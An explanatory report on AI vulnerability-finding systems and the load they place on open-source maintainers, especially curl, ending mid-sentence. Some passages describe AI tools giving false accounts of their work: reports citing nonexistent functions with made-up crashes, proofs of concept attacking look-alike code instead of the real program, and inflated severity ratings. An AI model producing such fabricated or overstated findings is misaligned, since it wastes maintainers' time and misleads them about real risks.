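# AI vulnerability discovery and maintainers' capacity to patch

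## How does a software flaw get found and fixed, and what has AI changed?

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use to do harm, such as reading private data, crashing a server or taking control of it. An ordinary bug only makes a program misbehave. Until recently, finding vulnerabilities in well-tested software took skills that few people have. AI systems built on large language models began to find them in 2024, and by 2026 they were doing so cheaply and in large numbers. Checking the findings, repairing the code and getting the repair onto people's machines still depend largely on people. Much of this work falls to the maintainers of open-source projects, many of them volunteers, who are responsible for code that anyone may read and reuse. If flaws are found faster than maintainers can fix them, known but unfixed flaws pile up, and attackers have longer to use them.

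### From discovery to an installed fix

FFmpeg, a free library that nearly every major video service relies on, had a vulnerability for sixteen years in its decoder for H.264, a common video format. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a table that records which slice of a frame each block of the picture belongs to. The table uses the number 65,535 to mean that a block belongs to no slice. An ordinary frame has only a handful of slices, so this was a harmless bug when programmers wrote the code in 2003, but a rewrite in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. If someone builds a frame with 65,536 slices, one of them is numbered 65,535, so the decoder mistakes a nonexistent block for part of that slice and writes data outside its own memory.

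Company security teams, academics and freelancers look for software flaws, some on a salary and others seeking bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders for valid reports. Researchers have long tested the video software FFmpeg by fuzzing, which means feeding a program millions of randomly generated inputs and watching for crashes. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), automated tools had run one faulty line of FFmpeg's code five million times without detecting the flaw. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic AI model, found it in early 2026.

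The finder then has to show that the flaw is real, which is called validation. The usual evidence is a proof of concept, an input that triggers the flaw. An exploit goes further and uses the flaw in an attack. Next, the finder reports the flaw privately to the maintainer. This begins an embargo, during which both sides keep the flaw secret.

The recipient then triages the report, which means deciding whether it is real, whether the flaw is a vulnerability and how serious it is. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which looks after open-source projects such as Kubernetes, warns that one low-quality report can take hours to days to evaluate, and that maintainers often do this work in their spare time. Some of these decisions require knowing what the software is for. For example, if a program already needs administrator rights to run, its ability to do things only an administrator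 may do is not a vulnerability. Carlini and colleagues rated the FFmpeg flaw below critical because it lets an attacker write only a few bytes out of place and would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

A patch is the code change that removes the flaw. CNCF's rule is that whoever owns the code is responsible for the fix. A finder can suggest a change, but maintainers know the codebase better. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what AI can do in vulnerability research, cites a study of 4,080 security fixes in which about 7% failed to remove the vulnerability completely. Once the patch is ready, maintainers release a new version, usually with a public advisory and a CVE record, which gives the vulnerability a standard identifier. Most disclosed vulnerabilities receive a CVE record.

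A fix protects only people who have installed it. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, splits the remaining delay into two steps. A company that builds on someone else's code must first add the repaired version to its own product, and then the user has to install the product's update. Home users install updates themselves. Firms have paid administrators to do it, but earlier research cited by Lbath and colleagues found that a patch for client software could take more than six months to reach 90% of an enterprise's machines. Only installation closes the exploit window, the time during which attackers can use a flaw because users do not yet have the fix. A flaw that attackers use before any fix is available is called a zero-day, though researchers also use the word loosely for any flaw the maintainer does not know about.

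### Why 90 days

Under the custom of coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately and gives the maintainer a fixed time, commonly 90 days, to fix it before publishing the details. The deadline puts pressure on slow vendors, and the embargo protects users in the meantime. Since 2021, Project Zero has followed a "90 + 30" policy, which allows 90 days for the fix and, if it arrives in time, another 30 for users to install it.

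Secrecy protects users only as long as nobody else finds the flaw. Lbath and colleagues point out that the custom therefore assumes discoveries are rare, and they cite a 2017 estimate that other people rediscover about 5.7% of privately held zero-days in a year. If spread evenly, that is roughly 1.4% over 90 days, a small risk to accept for an orderly fix. But the estimate dates from a time when the finders were people with different habits, looking in different places. Two people who run the same model over the same file may well find the same flaw. The Decoder reported in *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* that the security researcher Himanshu Anand no longer assumes a finder is probably alone. Lbath and colleagues note that in October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in the web language PHP within six weeks, and exploitation attempts began before the embargo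 ended. One case doesn't establish how often this happens, but Linux maintainers now ask finders to treat any bug they found with a language model as already public.

Disclosure deadlines are getting shorter too. On 13 November 2026, Project Zero announced that it was giving up its 90 + 30 policy, partly because of the risk of rediscovery and partly because it now finds several vulnerabilities a week in targets that used to yield a few a year (Silvanovich, 2026, *Policy and Disclosure*). Its deadline will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028 (Arghire, 2026, *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*). Three days after the announcement, Anthropic set deadlines of 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for the rest (Anthropic, 2026, *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*). It too cited the risk of rediscovery,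 which AI increases (Zorz, 2026, *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*).

A shorter deadline does not give volunteer maintainers more time to work on fixes. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* partly accounts for this. It keeps the 90-day deadline for reports made before 1 January 2027, offers a possible 14-day extension to maintainers who are making progress, and rules out sending a project large volumes of findings without first trying to agree on a pace. For flaws that attackers are already using, the target is seven days.

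### How an AI bug finder works

In the set-up that Carlini and colleagues used for Mythos Preview, engineers put the program and its source code in a container with no internet connection and give the model a paragraph essentially asking it to find a vulnerability. The model reads the code, hypothesizes where it might fail, and runs the program to test the hypothesis, adding debugging output if the result is unclear. It repeats these steps and ends with either a bug report and a proof of concept or no finding. To avoid finding the same flaw hundreds of times, the engineers run many copies of the model, each on a different file. The model sets the order by scoring files from 1, such as a file of constants, to 5, such as a file that parses raw data from the internet. A final copy reads each report and judges whether the flaw is real and important.

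A language model can write a convincing report of a flaw that doesn't exist, so the reliability of a finding depends almost entirely on how it is tested. According to NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a professor who works on the AI bug finder XBOW, told an audience "not to trust language models when they tell you there's a vulnerability" and argued for checks that don't use a language model.

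Such a check exists for memory-safety flaws. Programs in C and C++ handle memory directly, so a mistake can make them read or write in the wrong place, as in FFmpeg. A memory checker such as AddressSanitizer detects these errors and stops the program, so the finder can discard any suspected flaw that doesn't cause a crash. Anthropic sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 bugs found by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and all of them turned out to be real.

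A flaw in logic or permissions leaves no such trace. If a login page lets a visitor in without a password, nothing crashes and no memory is misused. The program runs as written, but it doesn't do what its designers meant. Mythos Preview can often infer what they meant, and it has found complete bypasses of login checks. Carlini and colleagues concede, however, that they lose the near-perfect confirmation for flaws of this kind. Even a crash doesn't always prove that the application is flawed. Contributors to CNCF's guidance have seen proofs of concept in which a model wrote code resembling the application and attacked that instead, so the crash was real but the application may have been sound.

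### From Big Sleep to Mythos Preview

The first well-known find was a modest one, a memory-safety flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine. Big Sleep, an agent (a system in which a language model plans and carries out steps by itself) from Project Zero and Google DeepMind, found it in October 2024. According to Google Project Zero (2024), the team showed the agent recent changes to the code and asked for related problems that might remain. The agent's first test failed because a required extension was missing, so it looked for a substitute and tried again, and the program crashed. As in FFmpeg, the flaw came from a special value. SQLite uses -1 in place of a column number to mark the row identifier, but one function expected an ordinary column number. The developers fixed the flaw the same day, before any official release contained it. The team later ran a fuzzer for 150 CPU-hours without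 finding the flaw, but judged that a fuzzer built for the target would probably do at least as well as their agent. They did not report a cost.

The US defence research agency, DARPA, ran a competition called the AI Cyber Challenge. Its *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the results of the August 2025 final, in which seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code based on real open-source projects. The organisers had planted 63 flaws. The systems found 54 of them (86%), up from 37% in the semifinal a year earlier, and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted, and wrote patches for 11 of those.

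DARPA put the cost at about $152 per task and compared it with bug bounties, which run from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands. The comparison makes the AI systems look somewhat cheaper than they were, since a proof and a patch for the same flaw could each count as a task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists total spending of $359,000, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct flaws, planted and real. That is still low for a serious flaw.

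In 2025, the start-up XBOW used its system to search for flaws in live websites through HackerOne, where companies run bug bounties. By June it ranked first in the US on the platform. According to XBOW's *The Road to Top 1*, it submitted nearly 1,060 reports. The system found all the flaws automatically, but staff reviewed each report before submission to comply with HackerOne's rules. XBOW built separate checks to confirm particular kinds of flaw. For cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets code to run in someone else's web page, a browser visits the page and records whether the code ran. XBOW published no cost figure.

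The post says that programme owners confirmed every submission, but its own tally contradicts this. They had resolved 130 and acknowledged 303, while 208 were duplicates, 209 were "informative", 36 were not applicable and the rest were still open. Lbath and colleagues put the confirmed rate, the share of reports that recipients accept as real, at 72% of the 886 closed reports. That figure is correct only if duplicates count as genuine, in which case somebody had already reported almost a third of XBOW's genuine finds. Bounty programmes attract many searchers, so this is weak evidence about old library code, but it shows how quickly finds can stop being scarce under those conditions.

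Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, far surpassed these three systems in scale. It produced thousands of findings that it rated high or critical, almost all of them without human help after the first prompt. A thousand runs over OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. One was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines remotely. The run that found it cost under $50, but as Carlini and colleagues say, nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be. Several hundred runs over FFmpeg cost about $10,000. The model was also far better at exploiting flaws. Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in one version of Firefox into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits from them.

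By late May, outside security firms (and in a few cases Anthropic) had assessed 1,752 of the open-source findings that the model rated high or critical, according to the first update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Of these, 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% deserved a high or critical rating. In April, expert contractors had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. The larger sample suggests that the ratings are too high more often than the April review indicated. This matters because maintainers with many reports to sort need accurate ratings.

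Anthropic withheld the model from general release and gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations could run it on their own code and on open-source projects. To cover the cost, Anthropic offered credits worth up to $100 million, which can pay for writing patches as well as finding flaws. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) of input and $125 per million of output. Anthropic gave a much smaller sum, $4 million, to open-source security organisations to help maintainers respond. When the programme began, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In October it opened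 three tiers of access to qualifying security professionals.

### Public and open-weight models

Finding vulnerabilities does not require Mythos Preview. Contributors at CNCF have had success with widely available commercial models and very simple prompts. Lbath and colleagues had AI agents score published results, then checked every step themselves. They conclude that by November 2026 agents could find and validate real vulnerabilities unaided using models at every level of access, with about nine in ten results holding up. That includes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so no company can withdraw them or monitor their use. In October, a published set-up ran one such model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on a production codebase, and 94.5% of its reports proved true. Only restricted models had shown that precision on code that experts and fuzzers had searched for years.

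Estimates of how far open-weight models lag depend on how the lag is measured. In vulnerability discovery, the first documented success on real software by an open-weight model came about 10 months after the first by any model if most of a model's findings must hold up, and about 14 months after if they must be as precise as an expert's. These are upper limits, because a success counts only once someone has tried the model on real code and published the result. The lag is about 8 months on twelve security benchmarks, and the UK AI Security Institute and the research group Epoch AI put it at 4 to 7. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, came out in August 2026, four months after Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's own comparison on browser-engine flaws, it built complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, against 14% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic had expected in June that many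 other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, but Z.ai had one in about two, at least on that benchmark.

AI's effect on repair is harder to judge. By October 2025, Google's CodeMender agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects. On a benchmark of real vulnerabilities, the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash fixed 80%, compared with 81 to 84% for two OpenAI models. But few reports give the number of AI-written patches that prove sound when maintainers review them, and Lbath and colleagues found that remediation is the least measured part of the field.

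## What do AI-assisted reports cost the people who maintain the code?

People have to assess what AI bug finders report and fix the real bugs, and the curl project has kept an unusually detailed record of that work. curl is a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet. It runs in phones, cars, televisions and printers, and its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that it has perhaps thirty billion installations. Stenberg has worked on curl full-time since 2019 and describes its security work in blog posts and a weekly email. The record is largely his own account, but curl's policy is to publish every vulnerability report once the team has dealt with it, so outsiders can check much of what he says.

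### Invented flaws and the end of the bounty

From April 2019, curl rewarded valid reports through HackerOne, and for most of that time a sponsor called the Internet Bug Bounty provided the money. Curl received 477 reports in the first five and a half years. About 15% described real vulnerabilities, 19% ordinary bugs and 65% neither. The useless reports did little harm, because maintainers can dismiss worse reports faster.

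That changed in 2025. Stenberg wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that by July about 20% of the year's submissions were AI slop, the maintainers' name for plausible but worthless AI-generated reports. Only about 5% were genuine vulnerabilities. Stenberg later showed an audience a typical example, which blamed a function that does not exist and offered a made-up crash and debugging session as proof. Reports that looked human had also got worse, and Stenberg suspected that AI had misled many of their authors.

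Each report took three or four of the security team's seven members between half an hour and three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. Some of the team might have only three hours a week for curl, so one bad report could use up all the time a volunteer had that week. Eight reports had arrived in the week before Stenberg wrote the post.

HackerOne lowers the reputation of people who send invalid reports, but a newcomer can just open another account. Stenberg considered charging a fee for each report but decided against it because handling international payments and refunds would create more work and the fee would deter some honest finders. Instead, on 31 January 2026, curl ended its bounty, which had paid out over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Stenberg hoped this would remove the incentive to invent flaws, but acknowledged that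 he might be wrong.

HackerOne's figures only weakly supported the theory. Reports to curl had risen sharply over the previous year, while reports to comparable open-source programmes, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, had mostly stayed flat or fallen slightly. Those programmes also paid bounties, so money alone can't explain the rise at curl.

### Better reports, and more of them

By April 2026, curl was receiving reports at a little over double the 2025 rate, according to Stenberg, even though it offered no reward. The reports had also become much better. Stenberg called the new period "high quality chaos" in an April post of that name, and later dated its start to about March. By October the slop had practically gone, and all of the hundreds of reports curl had received in recent months involved AI to some extent.

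Ending the bounty may have driven off some of the people who sent slop, but AI models were also improving over the same months, and we can't separate the two effects using curl's record. The record does show that people will now search curl for vulnerabilities without being paid. A bounty made sense when searching took a lot of skilled labour that somebody had to pay for, but what curl lacks now is people to judge the results.

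On 14 May, curl received 18 reports within 24 hours, as many as it typically got in two months in 2024. Later that month, in *The pressure* (2026), Stenberg put the average at more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. A release in June fixed 18 vulnerabilities, a record at the time. The next fixed nine, and version 8.23.0, on 14 October, fixed 24. curl released that version a few weeks early because of a flaw that Anthropic had found and curl rated high severity, the project's first at that level since October 2023.

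Within days of the release, curl was receiving about ten reports a day. In the week to 21 November it received only eight, none of them a vulnerability. Even so, on 5 December it had 19 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for the next release.

### Why a better report can cost more

A maintainer can reject a report about a function that does not exist after one search of the code. A competent report takes longer because the maintainer has to follow the whole argument, read up on the protocol involved and try to reproduce the problem. Stenberg had noticed by 2024 that a well-written but mistaken report takes more of a maintainer's time than obvious rubbish. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), the slides for a talk in October, he put the time at hours to days per issue. Once the team has confirmed a flaw, fixing it is usually quick.

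Maintainers spend much of that time deciding whether a bug is a vulnerability. Stenberg finds AI models bad at this, but says human reporters are too. Over most of 2026, about 43% of the vulnerability reports sent to curl described ordinary bugs. Many of these bugs depend on a sequence of calls or combination of options that real applications are unlikely to use. Others cause a failure every time, so a developer would notice them at once.

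curl has considered dismissing all low-severity reports, but the CVE system makes that difficult. curl issues its own CVE records, and if it refuses one for a real vulnerability, the finder can appeal and another body can issue it. The team therefore has to examine even trivial claims closely enough to defend a refusal.

Several people often run the same tools on the same code, so the team also receives duplicates. A newly announced fix can bring in more reports, because researchers feed it to their models to look for similar mistakes or for something it missed. Few reports include a fix. Nearly all are too long, running to hundreds of lines, often with repetition. The best reporters write a short first paragraph themselves and put the AI's text below it.

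Maintainers must then patch a confirmed vulnerability, find the change that introduced it, and write an advisory explaining it to users. The curl project also maintains three older branches for users who want only fixes. For the December release, it had to adapt 43 patches to them.

A simple calculation illustrates how the change in volume can affect a small team. It assumes that each report takes four hours of everyone's combined time, which is towards the low end of the range that Stenberg's 2025 figures imply.

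| Period | Reports a week | Hours a week at four per report |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 3.5 | 14 |
| May 2026 | 7 | 28 |
| Late October 2026, at the peak rate | 70 | 280 |

The last figure equals the full working week of seven people at 40 hours each. curl's security team had seven members in September 2025 but six by October 2026, and membership is unpaid. Stenberg typically works 50 hours a week on curl. If the other five each had three hours a week to spare, the team would have 65 hours, enough to handle about 16 reports if it did no other work. A surge of ten reports a day would overwhelm such a team within days, and the team would still be clearing the backlog weeks after the surge ended.

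Other work on curl suffered. In June, Stenberg apologised to contributors because security reports had kept him from reviewing their changes. He wrote in May that he was working more than ever, that his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time, and that he was worried about his teammates. He also described the mental toll of an ever-growing list of possible security problems, which an estimate in hours doesn't include.

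### Forty-five findings in one email

OSS Scanner, a free Anthropic service, searches important open-source projects for vulnerabilities. curl joined in late October, after Anthropic had found the high-severity flaw. On 5 November, an automated email delivered 45 claimed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs in a single archive. Stenberg entered the claimed vulnerabilities into curl's public issue tracker over several days to soften the effect on the team.

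According to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), the team judged five of the 45 (11%) to be vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs. The last was completely wrong and called for replacing correct code with a version that would have introduced the flaw it warned about.

So 41 of the 45 findings (91%) identified something worth fixing, compared with about 35% of reports in the bounty's first years. The confirmed rate doesn't reflect this improvement, because a correct report of a harmless bug counts as a failure. The 11% is also hard to compare with earlier rates, because curl had recently raised its threshold for a low-severity vulnerability.

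The scanner had rated 44 of the findings low and one medium, so it had not exaggerated their severity much. It mainly erred by calling ordinary bugs vulnerabilities, which maintainers feel they must deal with first. Many findings came with a suggested patch. Some patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through the long report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still unfixed thirteen days after the email.

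Stenberg wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial. In the first week of December, OSS Scanner sent 25 more, all rated low. The curl team put off dealing with them until after its release on 9 December.

### Can maintainers ignore the reports?

Reports to curl are now typically accurate, Stenberg writes in *ignore the slop* (2026), his reply to the many people who object to AI and have told him to ignore the slop. He adds that users are no safer if curl ignores a real vulnerability because an AI found it. The advice would have been reasonable for much of what curl received in 2025. But every recent report has involved AI, so a rule against such reports would have meant ignoring all of them, and the maintainers could not have picked out the high-severity flaw in October without reading them.

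Stenberg points out that no law requires an open-source project to fix anything. But curl's reputation depends on its security, and some of its developers earn a living by selling support, which obliges them to provide secure releases.

The objectors have a point about the least serious findings. Stenberg himself says that some flaws have almost no chance of causing real-world trouble, and that publishing a CVE record for one makes work for curl and for everyone downstream who has to respond. curl now classes more of these as ordinary bugs, which saves writing an advisory, but someone still has to read each report first.

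### What curl changed, and what it gained

On 26 October, curl stopped handling reports of low- and medium-severity flaws in private. People who find these flaws now post them in the public issue tracker, and only high and critical flaws stay secret until a fix is ready. Stenberg called the change part of a "survival strategy". It lets anyone help to judge the flaw, write the fix or check the advisory, though each report still needs as much work as before.

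A maintainer first labels each public report as awaiting assessment, then as low, medium or no vulnerability, and anyone may argue for a different verdict. A report that turns out to describe an ordinary bug is already in the public tracker, where it belongs. Attackers can also read the tracker, and Stenberg accepts that this gives them slightly longer to use a flaw before users have the fix, so curl limits the policy to less serious flaws. Secrecy had also become less useful once several people were finding the same flaws.

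curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* now asks people to explain problems briefly in their own voice and not to paste in long AI-generated text. Reports of serious flaws go through HackerOne again, still without a reward. The project has also cut the number of code changes that one contributor may have open at a time to two, after a steep rise in AI-assisted submissions of uneven quality. Stenberg suspects that some contributors do not understand the code their AI agents wrote for them.

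The public tracker has attracted volunteers who pick up reported bugs and return with fixes. By 21 November 2026, curl had merged code from more than 200 people that year, a record for the project. Stenberg thinks AI gives many newcomers the help and confidence they need. He now spends more of his time reviewing their work, so some of the burden has moved from writing fixes to checking them.

AI has helped curl in other ways. Finders now usually supply a working demonstration of the flaw, which used to be one of the hardest parts of a report to produce. The project runs AI code analysers, and AI review bots check contributions alongside the maintainers. In September the security company Aisle reported 160 bugs it had found while scanning curl for vulnerabilities, and included patches for many of them. Because Aisle labelled them as ordinary bugs, the team could handle them in any order with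 no deadline.

### Is curl typical?

Stenberg's October slides list nearly thirty other projects under the heading "The drowning", including the Linux kernel, Firefox, Python, Django, Git and Wireshark. The list suggests that the problem is widespread, but it doesn't include the number of reports or hours for any project. The Linux kernel's rule on AI-found bugs goes further than curl's policy because it treats even severe flaws, which curl would still keep private, as already public.

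curl differs from most projects in ways that pull in both directions. It is famous, which attracts people looking for flaws, and in 2025 it received far more noise than the programmes HackerOne compared it with. It also has a full-time lead developer, paying customers and decades of careful testing behind it. When Anthropic's Mythos Preview first scanned curl, it found a single low-severity problem. A less thoroughly tested project could expect more serious flaws among its reports, and a lone volunteer would have far less time to deal with them.

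Companies as well as volunteers face the imbalance between finding possible flaws and judging them. The slides include an example from Contrast Security, which sells security software and so has an interest in the conclusion. An AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, about 1,000 of them rated high. At half an hour of an engineer's time per finding, reviewing them would cost $128,000, about 400 times the price of the scan, not including the cost of any fixes. The half hour is an assumption, and it is short compared with the time curl spends on a report.

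## Are flaws being found faster than they are fixed?

If vulnerability reports arrive faster than maintainers resolve them, the backlog of unfixed flaws grows. The number of reports can jump quickly. The team behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, went from receiving about nine security reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70, according to Poireault (2026) in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*.

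*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) models the backlog of unfixed flaws, B, as dB/dt = a − r. Here a is the rate at which real, actionable flaws arrive, and r is the rate at which people fix them, which cannot exceed the team's capacity however large the backlog gets. Programmers also keep writing new code with new flaws, so even a team that has cleared the old ones faces a steady inflow. The backlog stays bounded only if average arrivals remain below capacity. Overload also disrupts triage, so serious flaws start to wait behind trivial ones. In Faghani's simulation of 260 connected systems, backlogs grew rapidly once arrivals passed capacity, but that is almost true by definition, and Faghani chose the parameters instead of measuring them. Whether real projects have passed that point depends on the actual values of a and r.

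### The queue in Anthropic's figures

Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of the flaws that its models have found in open-source software. Coopersmith (2026) quotes the dashboard's totals for 22 May in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a security mailing list. By that date, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers, who had patched 97. By 2 November, the totals were 5,087 and 629. Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about 3, so the number of reported but unpatched flaws rose from 1,499 to 4,458. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need nearly four years to fix the remaining flaws even if Anthropic reported no more.

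The share patched did improve, from 6% to 12%. The backlog tripled anyway, because reports grew so much.

| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers directly, without that review | 3,225 |
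| Total reported | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had replied to 3,635 reports, but at least 3,000 of those flaws had no patch. So most of the backlog consists of reports that maintainers have already answered.

A second backlog builds up before findings reach maintainers. Up to 4,100 confirmed findings had not been reported, some because they were duplicates and others because Anthropic and the firms lacked the capacity to report them. About 28,000 more candidates had been neither reviewed by a firm nor sent to a maintainer. Many of those may be worthless, but faster review would send maintainers more work even if the models found nothing new.

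### How much of the backlog is real?

In May, Anthropic said the number of patches was low partly because its 90-day disclosure window had only recently opened. That reason no longer applies to the early reports. Even if all 629 patches had been for the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, 967 of those flaws (61%) would still have been unpatched more than five months later.

Some of those 967 may not be separate flaws, however. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three totals fell between the October and November updates because the company had stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings. If the May total still included duplicates, there have been slightly more new reports since then than the subtraction gives, and the May backlog was slightly smaller than it appeared.

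Patches are also undercounted because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without publishing an advisory. Anthropic then relies on Claude to search for the patch, and nobody knows how many patches the search misses.

Other reported flaws will never need a patch. The firms' 94% confirmation rate includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because they affect code that an attacker can't normally reach. The firms also made these confirmations themselves, and maintainers may disagree. curl's team accepted only 5 of the 45 vulnerabilities that Anthropic's OSS Scanner reported, while Lbath and colleagues cite a confirmed rate of 97% at wolfSSL, a cryptography library. The reports sent directly are the least certain. Anthropic sends some of them unreviewed at maintainers' request, and in May its model rated only 175 of 1,129 as high or critical.

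In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) called it weird that almost nothing had been patched, suspected "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details. Anthropic does publish a cryptographic hash of each finding, a kind of fingerprint that anyone can use to check that the company hasn't changed the details by the time it releases them. But outsiders still can't judge most of the unpatched findings. The low patch rate is less suspicious than Schneier thought, because other programmes that send reports in bulk have similar rates, including one that began before language models could find bugs.

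So 4,458 is a poor estimate of the number of dangerous holes in open-source software, but the conclusion that the backlog is growing is much safer. To keep it from growing, maintainers would have had to patch nearly seven times as many flaws as Anthropic counted as patched, and patches that Anthropic missed are unlikely to account for a gap that large.

### Twice as many disclosures

Anthropic's programme is one of many sources of reports. Lbath and colleagues looked beyond it, using the public list of CVE records as it stood on 31 October 2026. The list gained 89,749 new records from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. October 2026 alone brought 16,949, nearly four times January's 4,302.

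The recorded flaws are also rated more severe. The share rated high or critical rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% in July to October 2026, and the rise remains when comparing only the same issuers and the same types of flaw. Where the age of the code is known, severe bugs at least ten years old were recorded 6 to 11 times as often per month as in 2025. The records showed no sign of the surge ending by October, though some practitioners expect it to end once AI has searched existing code.

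The timing of the increase is consistent with AI being a cause, but the records don't show how much of it is due to AI. Records that credit an AI system with the find numbered 268 in 2025 and 2,290 from January to October 2026, when they made up between 2.4 and 2.8% of the total in every quarter. These figures are a lower bound, because only 43% of the 2026 records name any finder and a person who used a model may not mention it. Six issuers (GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel, Chrome and Microsoft) account for two thirds of the increase, so changes in how a few organisations search for flaws and keep records could explain much of it.

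CVE records that vendors and projects issued for their own software rose 2.8 times, while those from third parties such as bounty programmes rose 1.6 times, which suggests that owners are doing a growing share of the searching. Since a CVE record usually accompanies a fix, owners are probably also repairing far more flaws than they used to. GitHub's advisory database shows a similar jump. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) counted 10,492 reviewed advisories for 2026 by late September, compared with fewer than 3,700 in each of the three previous years.

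### Steady fix times and a growing backlog

If maintainers were falling behind, fixes would probably take longer. Lbath and colleagues checked this in 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to vendors and gives them 120 days to respond. In every year from 2016 to 2026, the median time from report to released fix was between 96 and 119 days. The median for the most recent quarter was 148 days, the highest in the series, but the data for that quarter cover six weeks and only 28 fixed cases. Chrome's median time to fix flaws reported by outsiders fell from 50 days in 2020 to 2023 to between 36 and 45 days in 2026. Chrome took 16 to 26 days to fix flaws whose reports named an AI finder.

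The backlog could be growing despite all this, because fix times are measured only for flaws that have been fixed. Suppose a team can fix ten flaws a month, taking about 100 days over each. It can keep up with ten reports a month. If it receives 100, it might fix the ten most serious in the usual 100 days. The median fix time would then stay the same, even though the backlog grew by 90 flaws a month. Fix times would lengthen only if the team handled reports in order of arrival.

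According to Anthropic's May figures, maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a high- or critical-severity flaw, but they had patched only 75 of the 530 they had received.

The Zero Day Initiative sample also covers a different kind of report. None of its credits names an AI system, and it measures how vendors treat reports from an established intermediary with a deadline. It is good evidence that this older route still works, but it provides little evidence about what happens when an open-source volunteer receives forty findings from a scanner.

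The share of reports fixed is the better measure of whether flaws are being found faster than they are fixed. Lbath and colleagues compiled it for nine sets of reports. OSS-Fuzz is an automated fuzzing service for open-source projects in general, and syzbot is one for the Linux kernel. Patch the Planet is a programme run by the security firm Trail of Bits.

| How reports reach the code's owner | Programme | Reported | Fixed | Share |
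|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the owner's workflow | OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |
| Curated | Project Zero, 2019 to 2021 | 376 | 351 | 93% |
| Curated | Big Sleep | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| Curated | FuzzingBrain | 62 | 36 | 58% |
| Bulk | syzbot, within 90 days | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
| Bulk | Patch the Planet | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| Bulk | Anthropic, reviewed by a firm | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
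| Bulk | Anthropic, sent directly | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |
| Bulk | XBOW on HackerOne | 1,060 | 130 | 12% |

(The study puts nine of Anthropic's reports in a different category from the dashboard, hence the slightly different counts.)

Maintainers fixed 58 to 94% of curated reports but only 5 to 26% of bulk ones. The syzbot figures predate AI bug finders, so bulk reports had a low fix rate before AI made the problem much larger. Lbath and colleagues warn against attributing the whole gap to how bugs are reported, since the programmes also differ in their targets and in the validity, severity and age of their findings. XBOW's rate of 12%, for example, is low partly because many of its reports were duplicates, rejected or still unjudged. The rate rises to 30% if only resolved and acknowledged reports are counted.

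The two Anthropic rows are a fairer comparison, though still a rough one. Severity probably explains some of the gap between 25% and 5%, since the firms give priority to serious flaws. The rest may come from the firms' work before a maintainer sees anything, which includes reproducing the problem, checking that no fix exists and writing a proper report. Age doesn't explain the gap, because the direct reports made up 1,129 of the 1,596 sent by May and so are probably older on average.

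### What raises the capacity to fix?

Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, offer a useful way to count the work. In words, their formula is:

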